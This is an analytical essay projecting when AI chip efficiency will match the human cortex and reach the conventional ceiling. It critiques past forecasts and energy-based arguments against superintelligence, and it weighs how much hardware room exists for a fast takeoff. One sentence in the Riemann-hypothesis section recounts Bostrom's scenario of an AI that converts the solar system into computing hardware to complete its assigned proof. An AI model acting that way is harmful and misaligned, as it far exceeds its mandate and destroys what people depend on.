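The last test is whether a device will still be more efficient than conventional chips when it reaches the market. If conventional chips improve by 30% a year, they become 3.7 times as efficient in five years. A device that is twice as efficient as today's chips but takes five years to reach the market will therefore be less efficient than the conventional chips available by then.

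## Projecting the trend past the human level

If recent trends continue, AI hardware in real use will match the cortex's synaptic events per joule between 2030 and 2041. Conventional chips will reach their efficiency ceiling around 2040. AI has already produced expert-level work. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the model probably ran on hardware that is less efficient per operation than a cortex.

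### Working out the dates

At a steady yearly growth rate g, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln (target / starting value) / ln (1 + g)

The B200 of 2024 is a convenient starting point, with a peak of 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits. The estimated ceiling for conventional chips at that precision is 2.9 × 10^14, or 129 times as high. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports, getting there takes

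ln 129 / ln 1.4 = 4.86 / 0.336 = 14.4 years

At the slower pace of one doubling every 2.6 years, the seven doublings needed take about 18 years. The same calculation gives a date for each estimate of the cortex's efficiency.

| Target | FLOP/J | Multiple of the B200 | Date at 40% a year | Date at a doubling every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, synaptic events, low | 3.5 × 10^12 | 1.6 | 2025 | 2026 |
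| Cortex, synaptic events, high | 3.5 × 10^13 | 16 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Matching the brain's abilities, low | 5 × 10^13 | 22 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Ceiling for conventional chips | 2.9 × 10^14 | 129 | 2038 | 2042 |
| Matching the brain's abilities, high | 5 × 10^15 | 2,200 | Above the ceiling | Above the ceiling |

The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five either way, which shifts the date chips would reach it by about five years at the faster rate and six at the slower one. Chips could therefore reach it as early as 2034 or as late as 2048. The highest estimate for the brain is 17 times the ceiling, so conventional 16-bit chips would not reach that estimate even if the ceiling were five times higher.

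In the first two years of the projection, efficiency has grown more slowly than 40% a year. At that rate, a leading chip of 2026 would reach 4.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, but Nvidia's Rubin reaches only about 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12. At 8 bits, Rubin is 1.7 times as efficient as the B200, an increase of 30% a year. The projection in the slower column is probably more accurate.

These dates assume that hardware runs at peak efficiency. Hardware in use achieves about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/J at 16 bits, or 18% of the B200's peak. If that share stays the same, hardware in use will reach the low count of synaptic events between 2030 and 2032 and the high count between 2037 and 2041. At the ceiling, it would achieve about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which barely equals the lowest estimate for matching the brain's abilities. It is therefore much less certain that hardware will reach parity in real use than at peak efficiency.

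### Forecasts that tied AI to hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. They estimated how much a brain computes, then extended the trend in computing until a machine could do as much. They used the price of computing instead of its energy use, but the method is the same.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used chess to check his retina-based estimate of the whole brain's computing power, 10^14 operations per second. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the power of about 3 × 10^12 operations per second at chess, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess. Computer performance was then doubling every 12 months, and he predicted that machines suitable for humanlike robots would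 appear in the 2020s.

His forecasts had changed a good deal by then, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Moon landings, in about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

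Between his second and third forecasts, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the assumed price of the machine tenfold. The predicted date hardly changed, however, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains by 2049. He assumed the growth rate would itself keep rising, which made his curve steeper than an ordinary exponential. An appendix to his later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses 10^16 for a machine that performs the brain's functions and 10^19 for one that simulates every connection in detail. Under the appendix's formula, this thousandfold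 difference delays the date by only about nine years. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly named 2029 as the year when AI will be able to do everything a human can. He gives 2045 for the "singularity", when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

We can test both forecasts against hardware prices. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that hardware cost about $3 per 10^9 FLOP/s, fairly close to the $1 that Moravec's graph implied. By 2023, an H100 performed about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and cost about $30,000, or 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000. That is a third of Moravec's target and about a six-hundredth of Kurzweil's. Most of the gap from Kurzweil's target comes from his estimate of the brain's computation. If he had assumed one spike per second instead of 200, his estimate would have been 10^14, the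 same as Moravec's.

Moravec also underestimated how much developers would spend on computing. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. He therefore expected human-level machines only once a $1,000 computer was powerful enough. Developers have since spent far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can copy it to serve millions of users. Moravec's own paper describes this advantage, with factories training robots on large computers and copying the results into smaller ones.

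Neither writer thought hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come largely from studying the brain.

### What AI achieved before parity

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, the blogger Zvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove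 the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Riemann hypothesis also appears in older arguments about AI and energy. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* refers to a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI system told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The hypothesis has since been proved without that much hardware.

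At the time of these results, the cortex probably still performed 4 to 44 times as many operations per joule as the 8-bit hardware in use. A machine can therefore do expert work in at least one field without matching the cortex's efficiency.

They don't show that AI has reached the human level in everything. Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the approach before Claude pulled ahead of him. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a system could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A forecast based on efficiency could not have predicted such an uneven pattern, because a chip uses the same energy per multiplication whatever the program is for.

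### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a machine much more intelligent than people is very unlikely on present kinds of hardware, because it would need more power than any country has. They estimate that power as

power of the machine = power of a brain × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains the machine has to outdo, and s is the factor by which it has to outdo them. The paper sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

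The projection depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. Scaling up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, compared with the 12 watts they assume for the brain. They put the ratio at 9 × 10^8. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply the ratio by 30,000 to get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

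The correction for speed is sound, but the ratio before it is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the published figure. Using the correct ratio doesn't make superintelligence practical, because a machine three times as capable as one person would still need 200 times the United States' 2022 generating capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts.

A much larger problem is the use of a biological simulation to estimate how much energy intelligence requires. The Blue Brain model includes details of molecules and cells that a machine may not need. Schöfmann and colleagues measured the energy per synaptic event in a simulation with simple model neurons. At that rate, simulating a whole human cortex in real time would take about 700 kilowatts. Blue Brain's approach would take roughly 8 × 10^13 watts for a whole brain, about a hundred million times as much.

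Dettmers had already warned in 2015 against using brain simulations to predict AI. A simulation can reproduce realistic electrical activity without recognising an apple, so the resources it uses are a poor guide to those needed to recognise one. His objection is more convincing because he was not optimistic about AI.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but they insist that the machine must do the same amount of computation. The table shows their equation's results for different inputs.

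| Value of f | Brains to outdo | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^13, as published | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| 2.7 × 10^13, as published | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 W |
| 6.8 × 10^12, division corrected | 1 | 2.4 × 10^14 W |
| 6.8 × 10^9, corrected and without biological detail | 1 | 2.4 × 10^11 W |
| 4 to 44, synaptic events against 8-bit hardware in use | 1 | 140 to 1,600 W |
| 4 to 44, synaptic events against 8-bit hardware in use | 8 billion | 1.2 to 13 × 10^12 W |

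With the division corrected and the paper's allowance of 1,000 included, outperforming one person takes a fifth of American generating capacity. If the estimate is based on a count of synaptic events instead, it takes about as much power as an electric kettle, or less. Even the highest ratio for 8-bit hardware in use, 6,300, gives only about 230 kilowatts.

The last row is the best remaining version of Stiefel and Coggan's argument. A machine that had to outdo all human brains combined would need at least as much power as the United States can generate. But people's skills overlap, and most people aren't working on any given problem. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people working together don't produce exactly ten times what one does.

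They would probably not accept the Riemann proof as a counterexample, because their paper excludes success in limited domains such as chess. But the proof does count against their claim that clever programs can't be "truly intelligent", and against the broader assumption that hard intellectual work requires at least as much computation as the brain performs.

### Whether physical limits will stop AI first

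Dettmers doubts that AI will surpass people by much. In a comment quoted in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, he says computers will soon reach hard physical limits, including the speed of light and the removal of heat, and he considers only two more orders of magnitude of capability realistic. The writer replying to him found this hard to believe, since machines already performed 10^18 operations per second and Dettmers's estimate for the brain, 10^21, was only a thousand times higher.

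Hardware has since closed most of that gap. Nvidia's planned 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips would have a combined 4-bit peak of

40,000 × 3.5 × 10^16 = 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second

The site could not sustain this, and 4-bit operations are very simple. Still, one building can now in theory match the highest serious estimate for a brain, so physical limits have not kept computers far below that estimate.

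Dettmers returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, again arguing from the physics of computing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast, he debated Dan Fu, who works on AI software at Together AI. Dettmers argued that moving data to and from memory holds progress back. Fu's main evidence, given in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, is that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity and that running trained models often uses less than 10%.

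Both can be right about the hardware. Low utilisation largely results from the memory problem that worries Dettmers. Fixing low utilisation completely would speed up training at most fivefold, which equals about five years of progress at 40% a year, so it would only delay the limits.

### How much room there is for a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff, often called "foom", is a rapid rise in AI's abilities far beyond the human level. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the extreme version, in which AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

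Cannell argues that rapid improvement past the human level is less likely if the brain is efficient. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits of hardware, machines that matched it could still improve a millionfold, and AI systems that designed chips might make that improvement quickly. If the brain is already close to those limits, hardware that matches it has little room left to improve, so progress afterwards has to be slower.

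The ceiling for conventional chips gives a figure between the two. At 8 bits, it is 30 to 300 times the cortex's synaptic events per joule. That leaves 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of growth after parity, which would take 10 to 17 years at 40% a year. The argument that the brain is near a physical limit does not hold up, but the limit on conventional chips still supports Cannell's conclusion about hardware fairly well.

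Cannell's critics reply that energy efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. Aircraft passed birds in speed and range without matching their efficiency, because fuel was cheap, and AI developers can likewise buy more electricity. Energy makes up only about a tenth of the cost of computing. Cannell himself estimated that a machine built with 2021 chips and matching the brain's amount of computation might draw 1 kilowatt. He put electricity and cooling at about $2,000 a year and hardware rental at $5,000 to $20,000.

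The cost of electricity shows how large a disadvantage in energy efficiency would matter. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering a machine with the abilities of a skilled worker for a year would cost the following.

| Energy use compared with a 20-watt brain | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kW | $1,750 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $17,500 |
| 1 million times | 20 MW | $17.5 million |
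| 1 billion times | 20 GW | $17.5 billion |

A machine that used a thousand times as much energy as a brain could still be cheaper than many employees, but one that used a million times as much would have to do the work of hundreds of them to be cheaper. Cannell and the critics roughly agree on this, and they also agree that missing knowledge has been a bigger obstacle than chip efficiency. They disagree about how important energy will become later. Cannell expects energy's share of the cost to grow as other hardware improvements run out, and the rise in power from 700 watts for an H100 to a reported 2,300 watts for a Rubin fits this.

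### Software, chips and production

A Forethought research note estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude through better software, 2 to 6 through better chip technology and 5 through more chip production on Earth. With the upper figure for chip technology, the total is about 23 orders of magnitude.

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. The note assumes that a future model, GPT-6, will take 10^29 operations to train. If both computations are equally useful, the model is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. The note then adds 4 to 10 orders because the brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their data could be better, and evolution searched blindly. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

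The 10^29 figure is the weakest step, because it assumes that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The large training run compared earlier with a person's upbringing takes about 10^26 operations. Using that number shrinks the gap from five orders of magnitude to two and lowers the middle of the range from 12 to 9. The lifetime estimate is also uncertain. It corresponds to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, and his full range would move it by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

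We also can't predict how fast software will improve just from how much room it has to improve. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 15 years if software improved sixfold a year, but about 59 years if it improved 1.6-fold a year.

For chips, the lower figure of 2 orders of magnitude is the ceiling for conventional designs. The upper figure of 6 comes from the Landauer limit, but it falls to between 3 and 4 after allowing for real multipliers and reliable switches.

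The production figure is the product of two factors. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, which is a physical limit rather than a plan. Applied to today's total energy use, which Sharma puts at 2 × 10^13 watts, that increase would give 6 × 10^16 watts, or about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

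AI has also used up part of the first factor. Data centres of every kind used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and Forethought puts their share of world electricity at 1% to 1.5%, so the world's average supply is between 3 and 5 terawatts. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would be 0.6% to 0.9% of that if it ran all the time. Raising that share to 10% or 30% would increase AI's power use by between one and two orders of magnitude.

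If software contributes 9 orders of magnitude, conventional chips 2, and a larger share of today's electricity 1 to 2, the total is 12 or 13 instead of 23. Most of that still comes from software, and the software estimate has the least basis in physics.

### Whether AI could speed up the trend

AI could help to design better chips, which would run better AI, which could design better chips again. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* contains a simple model of this feedback. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so

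dW/dt = c × W

The solution is exponential growth. Suppose instead that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^a. If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date, which Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy are finite. If a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, because each advance hinders the next more than it helps.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether better design tools speed up progress. Moravec describes how engineers in the 1980s replaced drafting boards with workstations and automated more and more design steps, while the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to under nine months. Since 2000, chip designers have had vastly more computing power than before, but better tools have not made up for the end of Dennard scaling, and efficiency has doubled every 2.6 years instead of every 1.6.

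AI might help more than faster workstations, because it can supply ideas as well as calculations. If AI doubled the speed of progress, chips would reach the conventional ceiling in about 7 years instead of 14. Their efficiency would then stop improving, unless AI had also found a way to make a different kind of hardware work.

Takahashi explains that progress in hardware is harder to speed up than progress in software because a new device may depend on physical effects that nobody has measured. Someone has to build and test the device, and the test takes as long as the physical process does. Simulating the device often doesn't save time, because a computer has to model it at a finer level than the behaviour of interest and usually runs slower than the real device. AI can therefore speed up circuit layout, where engineers understand the parts well, far more easily than the search for a new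 transistor.

### Manufacturing, cost and electricity

A more efficient chip helps only if factories can make it at a reasonable price. A 2023 article in Asterisk reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, even though transistors kept shrinking. According to the article, printing circuits with light would reach its limits around 2029, and by about 2030 transistor gates would be so small that heat switches them at random. Stacking transistors in layers can fit more of them on a chip, but a layered chip is harder to cool than a flat one, so its energy per operation matters more.

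The same article shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when it extrapolates from a single bottleneck. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. If bandwidth kept growing at that rate and limited training, computation could grow only 17-fold by 2040, which the article described as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Developers had used stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, both of which the article had listed among possible solutions, and had also bought many more chips.

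Electricity has so far been easier to increase than efficiency. With both growing, the computation used in leading training runs increases about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes four and a half years, whereas efficiency gains alone would take almost 14. Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP/J, such a run would perform 3.5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 350 times as many as a run of 10^26 operations.

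If AI power capacity doubled every year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would equal the world's entire electricity supply in about seven years. Its growth must slow before then, and after that, efficiency gains will again determine much of how fast AI computing can grow. Low efficiency did not prevent today's AI, but it may limit how many copies of a future system the world can run.

Sharma estimates that, at 10^12 FLOP/J and 10^16 operations per second per brain, humanity's present energy use would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, and that AI computing in 2024 amounted to around a million. The 2 billion figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. If the hardware in use improved 129-fold, in step with the efficiency ceiling, the same energy would support roughly 260 billion.

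### Why nothing stops at the human level

It would be a coincidence if a machine stopped improving exactly at the human level, because the limits on chips are unrelated to human intelligence. The Landauer limit depends on temperature, and the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length and voltage. The brain has to run on about 20 watts, build itself from living cells and fit through a birth canal, and none of these restrictions applies to a data centre.

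Machines also have advantages that don't depend on efficiency. Kurzweil points out that one computer can copy in seconds what another has learned, while a person who has learned French would need years to teach it to someone else. A program that reached the human level would therefore exceed any single person in some respects.

Asterisk cites a scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times the computation lowers a language model's prediction error by about 11%. By that law, using the full 129-fold improvement in chips to train a larger model would lower its error by about 22%. Nobody has a formula for predicting whether a 22% lower error would give a model a new ability, such as running a company or proving a theorem. We therefore can't use the law to predict how far beyond the human level more computation would take a machine.

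Takahashi gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns. For many problems, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra step in a plan doubles the number of possibilities, a machine with 129 times the computation can plan only seven steps further ahead, such as 27 steps instead of 20. That is a useful improvement, but far less than a 129-fold one.

Even a modest gain in computation might have very large effects. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans build computers while chimpanzees don't. Some of that difference in ability comes from language and from knowledge accumulated over generations, so the comparison isn't a reliable measure of how intelligence grows with computation. Engineers can estimate to within a factor of about five how many operations computers will eventually perform per joule, but no comparable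 estimate exists for how much intelligence those operations will produce.
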